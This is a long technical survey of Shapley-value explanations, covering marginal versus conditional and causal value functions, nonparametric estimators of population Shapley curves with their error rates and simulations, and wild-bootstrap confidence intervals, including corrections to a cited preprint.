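Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but calculated it with marginal ones, which are much easier to compute and give the same result if the inputs are independent. Janzing and colleagues concluded that this approximation was itself the right quantity, and warned others against "improving" it. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues still used conditional expectations by default in their software for tree models, with an option to assume independence. Whitehouse and colleagues report that Lundberg's group favoured marginal averaging in the 2020 journal version because of its causal interpretation. They use marginal averaging too, and describe it as the dominant approach in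 recent work.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues tested the two approaches on loan applications. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value under each approach. They then set up to ten inputs to their averages, one at a time in the order of the ranking. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. But the test's design strongly favours marginal values, because in a linear model the marginal value β_j(x_j − E(X_j)) is exactly how much the model's score falls when input j moves to its average. The experiment does confirm that a rejected applicant who wants to know which entries drove the bank's score should look at marginal values, since changing an entry that the model ignores would not change the score.

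### Staying with combinations that occur

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that a subset's payoff should be the best guess of the prediction given the known inputs. The conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. In their simulations of a linear model with three equally correlated normal inputs, the usual marginal calculation was less accurate than every conditional method they tried once the correlation exceeded 0.05. However, they measured accuracy against the conditional values, so the result shows that marginal values approximate conditional ones badly but doesn't establish which of the two an analyst should prefer.

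*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) gives a more fundamental argument. For the two binary inputs that are always equal, the functions f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 and g(x_1, x_2) = x_2 give the same prediction in every case that can occur. Marginal averaging still credits only input 1 for f and only input 2 for g. Conditional averaging gives both functions the same explanation because it never evaluates them at impossible combinations of inputs.

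This matters when someone has a reason to hide what a model does. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, yet the overall marginal importance of sex fell to zero, while its conditional importance barely changed. Janzing and colleagues could answer that zero is correct, because the network no longer responds to the entry for sex. But that answer would mislead an auditor worried about how the network treats men and women.

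Marginal averaging also evaluates a model on combinations of inputs absent from its training data. Frye and colleagues showed the effect with artificial data in which 20 inputs normally took similar values. In 1% of cases, the first five inputs broke this pattern. A model detected these outliers perfectly, so a good explanation should have given those five inputs the five largest Shapley values. The marginal explanations failed to do this in about a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two thirds with the most noise. Marginal averaging had mixed values from different cases, which also broke the pattern and filled the calculation with artificial outliers. The conditional explanations failed far less often.

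Even a model that matches the true function perfectly on all real data can have misleading marginal values if it behaves differently elsewhere, as Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, point out. They propose a compromise that sets the known inputs as in marginal averaging but discards combinations outside a chosen region Z, such as the region where data occur:

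v(s) = E[f(X) | do(X_s = x_s), X ∈ Z]

The compromise protects against changes to the model outside Z, but it doesn't always keep an unused input's attribution at zero. If two binary inputs are always equal and Z contains only the equal pairs, either input determines the other, and the unused one receives half the credit.

Conditional averaging is also useful for studying the population, because each payoff is an average over real cases. If a classifier's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, its conditional payoffs approach the true probability of the outcome given the known inputs. Frye and colleagues checked this with survey data on drug use, in which ten yes-or-no answers predicted whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and measured how much accuracy each answer added. These gains agreed with the conditional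 importance of the answers in a single forest that used all ten.

### Different questions

Gnasso holds that the two approaches measure different quantities and that neither is always preferable. In one of Gnasso's simulations, the function is f(x) = 2x_1 + x_3, and the unused input X_2 has a correlation of 0.8 with X_1. The scores measure global importance by explained variance, so they are not heights of a curve. Knowing X_2 alone explains 0.8² × 4 = 2.56 units of the variance of f. Once X_1 is known, X_2 adds nothing, so the Shapley formula gives X_2 half of that, 1.28. Its marginal score is zero. Both scores are correct, because X_2 carries information about the prediction even though the function doesn't use it.

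After studying loans, Chen, Janizek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in biology. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional importance recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal importance. A gene that the lasso dropped could still receive conditional credit through its correlation with a gene it kept. Part of this advantage comes from the choice of model. An elastic net spreads its coefficients across correlated inputs, which already divides much of the credit among them before Shapley values are computed.

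The choice of averaging combines with the choice between a fitted model and the population:

| Function | Conditional averaging | Marginal averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | How much does knowing the input change the expected prediction? (Aas and colleagues) | How much does entering its value change the program's average output? (Janzing and colleagues) |
| Regression function | How much does knowing the input change the expected outcome? (Miftachov and colleagues) | How much does the input contribute if its value is combined with other inputs at random? (Whitehouse and colleagues) |

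A dealer who wants to guess a car's price from only part of an advertisement needs the conditional curve of the population. An auditor may want both curves of the fitted model, because a large difference between them shows that an input matters mainly through its correlation with other inputs.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a drawback of each choice: conditional averaging requires a further model of how the inputs are related, and marginal averaging evaluates the original model on inputs outside its training data. Because the two methods' results can look identical, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* urges researchers to state which value function they computed.

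### Why neither curve is a causal effect

Janzing and colleagues use "interventional" to mean changing the numbers entered into a model, which then outputs a prediction. They explicitly reject the reading that a marginal curve shows what would happen if someone changed an input in the real world. For example, if a model predicts a disease from its symptoms, entering milder symptoms could change the prediction but would not affect the disease.

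With conditional curves, a change in the expected outcome may come from the input itself or from another input correlated with it, as Miftachov and colleagues point out.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, show that no curve based only on the function and the distribution of the inputs can settle the matter. They consider a function that uses only input 2, such as m(x) = x_2, under several causal structures that produce the same data. With a correlation of 0.8, the contributions of input 1 are:

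| Causal structure | Conditional | Marginal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 affects input 2 | 0.4x_1 | 0 | 0.4x_1 |
| Input 2 affects input 1 | 0.4x_1 | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden factor affects both | 0.4x_1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, input 1 might be the season, input 2 the temperature and the outcome the number of bicycle rentals. The season affects rentals through the temperature, and marginal averaging misses this indirect effect. In the second row, input 1 might be the temperature, input 2 the season and the outcome hotel occupancy. Changing the temperature would not change the season, so the conditional contribution is misleading if read as a causal effect.

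The last column uses a third value function, which Heskes and colleagues define as the expected prediction after setting the known inputs in the real world, including any effects on the unknown ones. Computing it requires at least partial knowledge of which inputs affect which. The resulting causal Shapley value still differs from the full effect of an intervention. In the bicycle example, setting the season (input 1) to x_1 shifts the expected outcome by 0.8x_1. Its Shapley value is half of this, because the season adds nothing in the orders where the temperature comes first.

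A population curve has an additional problem because the regression function m may reflect factors missing from the data. For example, cars with powerful engines may also have better interiors. If the data do not record interiors, m attributes part of their value to engine power, and so do both curves. The marginal curve of m describes real interventions only if the inputs do not affect one another, no outside factor affects both an input and the outcome, and the outcome does not affect the inputs. These are strong conditions, and data on prices and attributes alone cannot confirm all of them.

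### What marginal averaging requires of the support

Unlike a fitted model, the regression function m has no value at combinations of inputs that cannot occur, but marginal averaging can require its value there. For example, no house has more bedrooms than rooms, but marginal averaging can combine the number of rooms in a small house with the number of bedrooms in a large one. The population's marginal curve is then undefined. An estimate of it would depend on how the chosen method extrapolates, and more data would not remove that dependence.

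Whitehouse and colleagues rule this out by assumption. Suppose someone builds recombined cases by taking the inputs in a subset s from one random case and the remaining inputs from another. For every s, they assume that a region of input combinations has positive probability among the recombined cases exactly when it has positive probability among real ones. This holds, for example, when the density is positive for every combination of the inputs' possible values. It generally fails when some values of one input exclude values of another.

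Possible combinations can still be far too rare to learn from. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore also restrict the ratio

ω_s(x) = f(x_s) f(x_{−s}) / f(x)

which compares how common a combination is among recombined cases and real cases. The average of ω_s raised to some power above 2 must be finite. For two standard normal inputs, the average of ω_s^k is finite only if the correlation is smaller than 1/k in absolute value, so their condition requires a correlation between −0.5 and 0.5.

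The linear example with ρ = 0.8 therefore fails the condition, even though every combination of its inputs is possible. The combination x_1 = 2 and x_2 = −2 is about five million times as common among recombined cases as among real ones. An analyst who knows that m is linear can extend the fitted plane to this point, but a local smoother would have practically no observations there.

Conditional averaging uses m only on the support, so it avoids impossible combinations of inputs. But the analyst has to either learn from the data how the inputs depend on one another or fit a separate regression for every subset of them. For their estimates, Miftachov and colleagues assume that the density of the inputs stays above a positive minimum on the support. Normal inputs satisfy this only within a bounded region.

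## Two ways to estimate a curve from data

To estimate a population's Shapley curves from a sample, an analyst must first estimate the components m_s. The component-based estimator fits a separate regression for every subset of inputs. The integration-based estimator fits one regression on all the inputs and then, for each subset, averages out the other inputs. Miftachov and colleagues analyse both as estimators of the conditional curve.

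In the ten-car example, the two methods calculate the average price of a powerful car of unknown age differently. The component-based method averages the prices of the three powerful cars and gets 14. The integration-based method takes the average prices of powerful new cars and powerful old cars, 20 and 11, and weights them by the shares of powerful cars that are new and old, which gives ⅓ × 20 + ⅔ × 11 = 14. The results agree because both inputs have only two values. With continuous inputs, both methods need smoothing, and they smooth differently.

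### A regression for every subset

The component-based estimate at a target point x takes four steps:

1. List all 2^d subsets of the inputs. With three inputs there are eight: the empty set, three single inputs, three pairs and the full set.
2. Choose a bandwidth h_s for each non-empty subset s, for example by cross-validation.
3. For each of these subsets, fit a local plane to the outcomes using only the inputs in s. This means finding the a and b that minimise Σ_i (Y_i − a − b·(X_{s,i} − x_s))² Π_{k∈s} K((X_{k,i} − x_k)/h_s). The height a is the estimate m̂_s(x_s). For the empty set, use the average outcome Ȳ.
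4. Insert the 2^d estimates into the Shapley formula.

This method needs no model of how the inputs depend on one another. A regression of price on engine power alone uses cars with similar engines, and those cars already have the mix of ages that goes with such engines. The estimated curves also sum exactly to m̂(x) − Ȳ, because Shapley's formula has this property for any payoffs.

Separate bandwidths matter because regressions on fewer inputs have more observations near each point and can use narrower windows. In theory, the best bandwidth h_s is proportional to n^(−1/(4+|s|)), where |s| is the number of inputs in s.

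The drawback is the number of regressions, which doubles with every added input. Ten inputs require 1,024 components and twenty require more than a million.

### One regression, averaged

The integration-based method also has four steps:

1. Fit the full regression m̂, which statisticians call the pilot estimator, with a bandwidth h suited to all d inputs.
2. For every subset s, estimate the conditional density of the remaining inputs given those in s.
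3. Average the pilot over that density: m̃_s(x_s) = ∫ m̂(x_s, x_{−s}) f̂(x_{−s} | x_s) dx_{−s}.
4. Insert these averages into the Shapley formula.

If the inputs are independent, step 2 is unnecessary. The analyst can hold the inputs in s at x_s, take the other inputs from each observation in turn, and average the predictions:

m̃_s(x_s) = (1/n) Σ_i m̂(x_s, X_{−s,i})

This average, which statisticians call marginal integration, comes from 1990s research on additive models. Linton and Nielsen (1995), in *A kernel method of estimating structured nonparametric regression based on marginal integration*, used it for models with two inputs. If m(x) = C + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) and each g averages to zero, then averaging m over the observed values of X_2 leaves approximately C + g_1(x_1). This recovers g_1 even if the inputs are correlated, because the average of g_2 is the same at every x_1.

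When inputs are correlated, however, the plain average is biased for conditional Shapley curves. It estimates the marginal payoff, which for a powerful car of unknown age is 15.5, while the conditional payoff is 14, and more data will not close that gap. An analyst who wants the marginal curve, as Whitehouse and colleagues do, needs this kind of average.

Miftachov and colleagues consider the main advantage of integration to be that it requires estimating only one regression. This saves a lot of computation with a random forest or a neural network, which an analyst trains once and can then query with little computation. It saves less with a local linear smoother, which has to fit a new weighted plane for every prediction. Estimating one component at one point by averaging over 2,000 observations can require 2,000 planes, while the component-based method needs only one. With this smoother,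 the saving comes mostly from choosing bandwidths for one regression instead of for 2^d − 1.

### Estimating the conditional densities

The conditional densities are usually as unknown as m. To average out a car's weight at 143 horsepower, an analyst needs the distribution of weight among cars with that much power. There are several ways to estimate it:

- Assume that the inputs are jointly normal. Their means, variances and correlations then determine every conditional distribution. For two inputs with mean 0, variance 4 and correlation 0.8, X_2 given x_1 is normal with mean 0.8x_1 and variance 1.44. The analyst draws many values of X_2 from this distribution and averages the pilot's predictions.
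- Use a copula, a function that describes how inputs depend on one another, separately from the distribution of each input alone. Gnasso represents the inputs in this way. If c is the density of the copula and F_k and f_k are the distribution function and density of input k, the joint density is c(F_1(x_1), …, F_d(x_d)) f_1(x_1) ⋯ f_d(x_d). Dividing it by the joint density of the known inputs gives the conditional density. Aas and colleagues have used vine copulas, which build c from copulas for two inputs at a time.
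- Estimate the densities by kernel smoothing, with no assumption about their shape.

Each way of estimating the input distribution adds its own error. If the inputs are normal, the error from estimating their means and correlations shrinks like n^(−1/2), faster than the error of the curve itself. Miftachov and colleagues give the error of a kernel density estimate as n^(−2/(4+d)), the same order as the error of the curve, so it doesn't become negligible as the sample grows.

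A wrong assumption causes a more lasting error. Suppose X_1 is standard normal, X_2 equals X_1² plus independent noise with mean zero, and m(x) = x_2. The inputs are uncorrelated, so an analyst who assumes joint normality would treat them as independent and estimate φ_1 as zero everywhere. The true conditional curve is φ_1(x) = ½(x_1² − 1), which is 1.5 at x_1 = 2.

The theory for the integration-based estimator assumes that the conditional densities are known. Its formulas for bias and variance therefore leave out the error from estimating those densities, which the component-based estimator doesn't have.

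### Why the full regression sets the rate

The Shapley formula is linear in the components, so the error of an estimated curve is a weighted sum of the components' errors:

φ̂_j(x) − φ_j(x) = Σ_{s ⊆ N} ω_{j,s} [m̂_s(x_s) − m_s(x_s)]

The weight ω_{j,s} is positive if s contains j and negative if it does not. For the curve of input 1 with three inputs, the weights and the best possible rates are:

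| Component | Weight in φ_1 | Best bandwidth | MISE of the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| m_123 (full regression) | ⅓ | n^(−1/7) | n^(−4/7) |
| m_12 and m_13 | ⅙ each | n^(−1/6) | n^(−2/3) |
| m_23 | −⅓ | n^(−1/6) | n^(−2/3) |
| m_1 | ⅓ | n^(−1/5) | n^(−4/5) |
| m_2 and m_3 | −⅙ each | n^(−1/5) | n^(−4/5) |
| E(Y) | −⅓ | none | n^(−1) |

As the sample grows, every error shrinks, but the error of the full regression shrinks most slowly and eventually dominates. Its weight is 1/d because input j arrives last in one of every d orders, and only then does its contribution involve the full regression. In large samples, therefore,

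φ̂_j(x) − φ_j(x) ≈ (1/d) [m̂(x) − m(x)]

MISE(φ̂_j) ≈ (1/d²) MISE(m̂) = O(n^(−4/(4+d)))

The O means that the MISE is at most a constant multiple of n^(−4/(4+d)) for large n. The integration-based estimator has the same rate. To halve the MISE, an analyst needs about 2.4 times as much data with one input, 3.4 times with three and 9.5 times with nine.

These estimates converge more slowly than n^(−1/2), and the theory needs smoothness assumptions. Whitehouse and colleagues object to both, but no other estimator could improve on the rate under the same assumptions. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that n^(−4/(4+d)) is the best worst-case rate for a regression function with d inputs and two continuous derivatives. If someone could estimate φ_j faster, they could subtract the smaller components, which are easier to estimate, and multiply by d to get an estimate of m that converges faster than Stone's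 result allows.

The proof of the rate contains a mistake. Miftachov and colleagues claim in their 2023 preprint that the square of the weighted sum is at most the sum of the squared terms, and they repeat the step in the 2024 revision. The claim fails whenever errors reinforce each other. For example, if two terms both equal 1, the square of their sum is 4, but the sum of their squares is 2.

The repair is simple. The positive weights sum to 1 and the negative weights to −1, so their absolute values sum to 2. Writing e_s for the error of component s, Jensen's inequality gives

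(Σ_s ω_{j,s} e_s)² ≤ 2 Σ_s |ω_{j,s}| e_s²

This bound has larger constants, but the rate is unchanged because the constants don't depend on n and the full regression still contributes the slowest term. The factor 1/d² in the large-sample formula is also unchanged, because all the other terms, including products of the full regression's error with smaller errors, vanish faster.

### An error shared by all the curves

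At a point inside the support, the component-based estimator with a common bandwidth h for the full regression has approximately

bias ≈ (1/d) × ½ μ_2 h² L(x)

variance ≈ (1/d²) × R σ²(x) / (n h^d f(x))

Here L(x) = ∂²m/∂x_1² + … + ∂²m/∂x_d² is the total curvature of the regression function at x. The other symbols mean the same as with one input, except that R is now the integral of the squared d-dimensional kernel. For a product of d copies of a one-dimensional kernel k, this is (∫k²)^d. Miftachov and colleagues print ∫k² without the power d. With three inputs and a normal kernel, their printed formula overstates the variance by a factor of about 12.6.

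The error is approximately normal in large samples, which makes confidence intervals possible, although a bootstrap works better in small ones.

Neither formula contains j because, to leading order, each of the d estimated curves receives an equal share of the full regression's error at a given point. If a regression on three inputs overestimates the price of a car by 3,000 euros, each input's estimated contribution is about 1,000 euros too high, even if one of the inputs has nothing to do with prices.

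Differences between contributions are easier to estimate, because the shared error cancels. With two inputs, the Shapley formula gives

φ_1(x) − φ_2(x) = m_1(x_1) − m_2(x_2)

which doesn't involve the full regression at all. For the powerful new car, the difference is 6 − 4 = 14 − 12 = 2. An analyst can therefore often tell which input contributes more at a point before knowing either contribution precisely.

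However, the errors become nearly equal only in enormous samples. With three inputs, the ratio of a pair component's MISE to the full regression's is proportional to n^(−2/21), so halving it takes a sample about 1,450 times as large. In samples of ordinary size, the smaller components still contribute a good deal of error, and this error differs between inputs.

### Why one bandwidth oversmooths

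The integration-based estimator uses the pilot's bandwidth for every component. That bandwidth, proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), balances squared bias and variance for the full regression but is too wide for the other components.

When d = 3, the best bandwidth for a component with one input is proportional to n^(−1/5), but the pilot's is proportional to n^(−1/7). At n = 2,000, if the constants are equal, the pilot's bandwidth is about 1.5 times as large. Bias is proportional to the square of the bandwidth, so it is about 2.4 times as large. The extra width brings little benefit, because averaging the pilot over the other two inputs already removes most of the noise. The component's squared bias shrinks like n^(−4/7) and its variance like n^(−6/7), so in large samples nearly all of its error is bias.

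Miftachov and colleagues expect the same problem with other methods, because the best depth for the trees in a forest, or the best size for a neural network, is also likely to differ between a regression on all inputs and one on only a few. An analyst could refit the pilot with a narrower bandwidth for each smaller component, but would then lose the advantage of a single fit.

### Is integration always more biased?

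In large samples the two estimators have the same variance and differ only in bias. For the integration-based estimator,

bias ≈ ½ μ_2 h² Σ_{s ⊆ N} ω_{j,s} E[L(X) | X_s = x_s]

The integration-based bias is a sum of 2^d terms, while the component-based bias has just one. Miftachov and colleagues conclude from this that integration inflates the bias, but half of the weights in the sum are negative, so the terms can cancel.

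The sum is the Shapley formula with L in place of m, so it equals the Shapley curve of the curvature. Smoothing turns m into approximately m + ½μ_2h²L, and integration computes the Shapley curves of this smoothed function. As with any fitted model, the error in the curves is the Shapley curve of the model's error. The component-based estimator instead divides the curvature at x equally among the inputs, because its smaller components have narrower bandwidths and therefore much less bias.

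The pilot's noise at x is mostly unrelated to its noise at distant points, so, unlike blur, it averages out of the smaller components. That leaves only the full regression's noise, which has a weight of 1/d under either method, so the two methods have the same variance.

A simple function shows that integration can have less bias. Let m(x) = x_1² + x_2² with independent inputs and a normal kernel, for which μ_2 = 1. The curvature is 4 everywhere, so the pilot is too high by 2h² at every point, and so is every average of it. The Shapley formula uses only differences between components, so the error cancels completely:

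½ [2h² − 2h²] + ½ [2h² − 2h²] = 0

For the component-based estimator, let g be the bandwidth of both one-input regressions. Each of them is too high by g², and the sample mean has no bias. The bias of φ̂_1 is then

½ [g² − 0] + ½ [2h² − g²] = h²

The cancellation occurs only if the analyst calculates the payoff of the empty set as the average of the pilot's predictions. If the analyst uses the average outcome Ȳ instead, the integration-based estimator also has a bias of h².

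For other functions the comparison goes the opposite way. One of the functions that Miftachov and colleagues simulate is

m(x) = −sin(2x_1) + cos(2x_2) + x_3

Its curvature is L(x) = 4 sin(2x_1) − 4 cos(2x_2). If the inputs are independent, integration assigns practically all of the first term to input 1 and all of the second to input 2. The component-based estimator gives a third of the total to each input. With normal inputs of variance 4, as in the simulation, the average squared biases, in units of (½μ_2h²)², are:

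| | Component-based | Integration-based |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1.8 | 8 |
| Input 2 | 1.8 | 8 |
| Input 3 | 1.8 | 0 |

Integration therefore has much more bias than the component-based estimate for the two inputs with curved effects, but no leading-order bias for the input with a straight-line effect. The component-based estimate for input 3 is biased by curvature unrelated to input 3.

### The simulations

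Miftachov and colleagues compared the estimators on simulated data with three normal inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 4. The correlation between inputs was either 0 or 0.8, and the noise was standard normal. Besides the additive function above, they used one with an interaction:

m(x) = −sin(2x_1) + cos(3x_2) + 0.5x_3 + 2 cos(x_1) sin(2x_2)

They used a normal kernel and chose a separate bandwidth in each direction by cross-validation. The integration-based estimator used the true densities of the inputs, which avoided the difficulty of estimating them. The table gives the MISE over 6,000 simulated datasets for the smallest and largest samples, with the component-based figure first in each cell. These figures are totals over a region of input space, so they are useful for comparisons but not as typical errors at a point.

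| Function | Correlation | Curve | n = 300 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | Input 1 | 8.84 / 14.79 | 1.83 / 1.91 |
| Additive | 0 | Input 2 | 8.53 / 8.72 | 2.13 / 2.43 |
| Additive | 0 | Input 3 | 3.05 / 0.34 | 0.66 / 0.07 |
| Additive | 0.8 | Input 1 | 7.29 / 7.81 | 2.24 / 2.10 |
| Additive | 0.8 | Input 2 | 7.99 / 8.87 | 2.22 / 2.37 |
| Additive | 0.8 | Input 3 | 2.69 / 1.27 | 0.87 / 0.34 |
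| Interactive | 0 | Input 1 | 9.31 / 12.76 | 1.90 / 2.45 |
| Interactive | 0 | Input 2 | 11.45 / 14.15 | 2.22 / 2.63 |
| Interactive | 0 | Input 3 | 1.74 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.08 |
| Interactive | 0.8 | Input 1 | 10.85 / 12.04 | 3.27 / 2.86 |
| Interactive | 0.8 | Input 2 | 11.89 / 14.34 | 3.00 / 3.57 |
| Interactive | 0.8 | Input 3 | 3.16 / 1.81 | 1.05 / 0.49 |

The errors fall about as fast as the theory predicts, or slightly faster. When the sample doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the component-based MISE for inputs 1 and 2 dropped to between 57% and 66% of its earlier value. The rate n^(−4/7) implies 67%. Both functions are linear in x_3, so the smoother can use a very wide window in that direction. This makes the problem closer to one with two inputs, where the rate implies 63%.

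The three curves have different errors at these sample sizes. For the additive function with independent inputs, the component-based MISE for input 3 was about a third of that for input 1 at both n = 300 and n = 2,000, whereas the large-sample formula predicts equal values.

For inputs 1 and 2, the component-based estimator had the smaller MISE in 29 of 32 comparisons across all four sample sizes. The three exceptions were all for input 1, with correlated inputs and at least 1,000 observations. The component-based estimator's lead was often small. In the additive case with independent inputs and n = 2,000, its MISE for input 1 was 1.83, compared with 1.91 for the other estimator. These values are much closer than the squared biases of 1.8 and 8, because the MISE also includes variance and the smaller components in the component-based estimate have some bias too.

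For input 3, integration was more accurate in all 16 comparisons, sometimes by a factor of more than nine. Miftachov and colleagues attribute this to the pilot's bandwidth. Because m is linear in x_3, cross-validation gave a window covering the whole range of that input, so the pilot used all the data to fit a straight line in that direction. With the component-based estimator, some of the regressions that included input 3 had narrower windows.

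Integration has another advantage here. When the inputs are independent, each difference in the formula for φ_3 is between two averages of the same fitted function, so any error in the pilot that does not depend on x_3 cancels. The component-based estimator subtracts regressions with separate bandwidths, so their errors only partly cancel. When the inputs are correlated, integration's errors also cancel only partly, because x_3 carries information about where the pilot is wrong. At n = 2,000 in the additive case, integration's advantage for input 3 shrank from a factor of 9.4 to 2.6 when the correlation rose from 0 to 0.8.

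Miftachov and colleagues report that the component-based estimator almost always has the smaller MISE, except for input 3. But the integration-based estimator had the smaller total MISE across all three curves in seven of the eight additive settings, although one of these was almost a tie, and in one of the eight interactive settings. If good estimates of the conditional densities are available, an analyst who expects several inputs to have nearly linear effects has less reason to prefer the component-based method than the theory suggests.

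Correlation between inputs made estimation harder in most settings. For the interactive function at n = 2,000, it raised the component-based estimator's MISE for input 1 from 1.90 to 3.27. When inputs are correlated, the conditional curve includes indirect contributions through the other inputs, which the estimator must also capture.

The researchers repeated the experiment with noise from a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a larger variance and more extreme values. The errors rose, for example from 1.83 to 2.26 for input 1 in the additive case with independent inputs and n = 2,000. The two methods compared much as before, with integration having the smaller error in 3 of the 32 comparisons for inputs 1 and 2 and in all 16 for input 3.

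### From three inputs to nine

A further simulation tested the component-based estimator with up to nine inputs, all with variance 4 and correlation 0.8. The additive function was m(x) = −sin(2πx_1) + sin(2πx_2) − …, with the signs alternating. Here Miftachov and colleagues report the average squared error at the observations, for input 1 only, and the time needed for one simulated dataset:

| Inputs | Regressions | Error, n = 300 | Error, n = 2,000 | Time, n = 2,000 |
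|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 7 seconds |
| 5 | 32 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 19 seconds |
| 7 | 128 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 1.5 minutes |
| 9 | 512 | 1.27 | 1.06 | 7.6 minutes |

Miftachov and colleagues present the run times as evidence that the method is practical. But with five or more inputs, the component-based estimator had a larger average squared error than an estimate of zero everywhere, even with 2,000 observations. Estimating zero would give an error of about 0.5, because the true curve of input 1 is practically −sin(2πx_1), whose average square is 0.5. The curve has this form because these sine waves repeat so quickly that knowing one input barely helps to predict the sine of another, even though the inputs are correlated.

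The function is unusually hard to estimate because it completes about eight full waves within two standard deviations of the mean. A smoother function would allow wider windows and smaller errors. But extra data also helped less as the number of inputs grew. Going from 300 to 2,000 observations cut the error by 55% with three inputs and by only 17% with nine.

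## Confidence intervals around a curve

An analyst can't calculate the error of an estimated curve, because the true curve is unknown. But they can use a single dataset to estimate how much the estimated curve would vary across repeated samples, and so how wide an interval around it should be. A 95% confidence interval at a point x comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true φ_j(x) in 95% of samples.

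### Computational and estimation error

In the ten-car example, the engine of a powerful new car adds 4 in one order of arrival and 8 in the other, so its contribution is the average, 6. A program that averages over k randomly picked orders makes a computational error with a standard deviation of 2/√k, or 0.2 after 100 orders. Using both orders once each removes this error.

Estimation error comes from which cars are in the sample. Ten other cars would have had different average prices from the 14, 12 and 20 in the example, and more computation on the original ten would not bring the estimate closer to the population's value.

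Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, analysed the computational error of KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for approximating Shapley values in models with many inputs. The method fits a weighted linear regression that predicts each subset's payoff from the inputs in that subset, and takes the coefficients as the Shapley values. It saves time by evaluating only a random sample of the subsets.

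Covert and Lee proved that the error of a slightly modified version of KernelSHAP is approximately normal, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of sampled subsets, so sampling four times as many subsets halves the typical error. They also ran both the original and modified versions 250 times on one prediction from census data. Nearly all the error came from variance, which was much lower in the original version, and the original's bias was negligible. A program can use these results to report its remaining computational error and stop once that error is small enough.

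Such an interval shrinks to zero width with enough computation, even if the model was trained on only 50 cars. It is badly misleading if the user wants the population curve, but reasonable if the user wants to explain that particular model, although the averages over unknown inputs still depend on a sample.

Miftachov and colleagues study estimation error, and they evaluate every component, so their component-based estimates have no error from sampling subsets. For larger problems, they note that an analyst can sample subsets, as long as the number sampled grows fast enough with the dataset to keep the resulting error negligible.

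### Why the normal limit does poorly in small samples

The large-sample formulas for bias and variance give a simple interval. The analyst estimates both, subtracts the bias from φ̂_j(x), and extends the interval 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the result. This interval has two weaknesses.

The formulas include only the error of the full regression. Suppose 1,000 observations are spread evenly over two inputs, neither of which affects the outcome, and each component is a simple average of the outcomes in a window covering a fifth of the range of each input it uses. The full regression averages about 40 observations, and each one-input regression about 200. If the noise has variance 1, the formula gives φ̂_1 a variance of ¼ × 1/40 = 0.00625. Including the errors of all four components, and the correlations between them from shared observations, raises the variance to 0.008, 28% more.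 The gap is usually wider when the inputs do affect the outcome, because the effect of the other input adds noise to each one-input regression.

The bias is also hard to estimate because it depends on the curvature of m, but an analyst can't safely ignore it. At the bandwidth that minimises the expected squared error at a point, the squared bias equals d/4 times the variance, however large the sample. A nominal 95% interval that ignores this bias covers the true value only 89% of the time with two inputs and 86% with three.

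### The wild bootstrap

A bootstrap replaces these formulas with simulation. It generates artificial datasets from a curve that the analyst knows, estimates the curve again from each one, and records how far the estimates miss. Miftachov and colleagues adapt a version called the wild bootstrap to the component-based estimator:

1. Fit every component m̂_s with its usual bandwidth h_s and combine the fits into the estimated curve φ̂_j(x).
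2. Fit every component again with a wider bandwidth g_s. These smoother fits, m̂_{s,g}, combine into a second curve, φ̂_{j,g}(x), which serves as the known truth in the simulations.
3. For every observation i and subset s, calculate the residual from the first fit, ε̂_{i,s} = Y_i − m̂_s(X_{s,i}).
4. Draw a random weight V_i for each observation. It is −0.618 with probability 0.724 and 1.618 with probability 0.276. (The exact values are (1 − √5)/2 and (1 + √5)/2.)
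5. Build a separate set of outcomes for every subset: Y*_{i,s} = m̂_{s,g}(X_{s,i}) + V_i ε̂_{i,s}.
6. Refit each component to its own new outcomes with the usual bandwidth h_s, combine the fits into φ̂*_j(x), and record the gap φ̂*_j(x) − φ̂_{j,g}(x).
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 many times, for example 1,000, and find the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the gaps.

The refits take little computation with a local linear smoother. Its estimate is a weighted sum of the outcomes, and the weights depend only on the inputs, so the analyst can calculate the weights once and reuse them.

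Enno Mammen proposed the two-point weights in 1993. They have mean 0, and their squares and cubes both average 1, so the new noise at each observation matches the size and skewness of the original residual. For example, a residual of 3,000 euros becomes about −1,850 or 4,850 euros. Each residual also stays with its own observation, so if prices vary more among luxury cars than among small ones, they do in the artificial data too. Shuffling the residuals between cars would destroy this pattern.

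The last step is to subtract the quantiles of the gaps from the estimate to get an interval. If the estimate is 6 and the quantiles are −1 and 2, the interval runs from 6 − 2 = 4 to 6 + 1 = 7. It should extend further down than up because the estimates in the simulations tend to be too high.

Miftachov and colleagues instead print a formula that adds the quantiles, in both the 2023 preprint and the 2024 revision. Their formula gives an interval from 5 to 8, which is shifted further in the direction of the error. The two intervals agree only if the quantiles are equally far from zero, so anyone implementing the method should subtract the quantiles.

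### Why each subset needs its own outcomes

A simpler bootstrap would generate one set of outcomes from the full regression and use it for every component. Suppose the ten cars are a sample, and each sold for exactly the price in the table. The full regression then has zero residuals, so the bootstrap would reproduce the same prices every time. The average price of a powerful car would always be 14, even though it could differ in another sample of cars.

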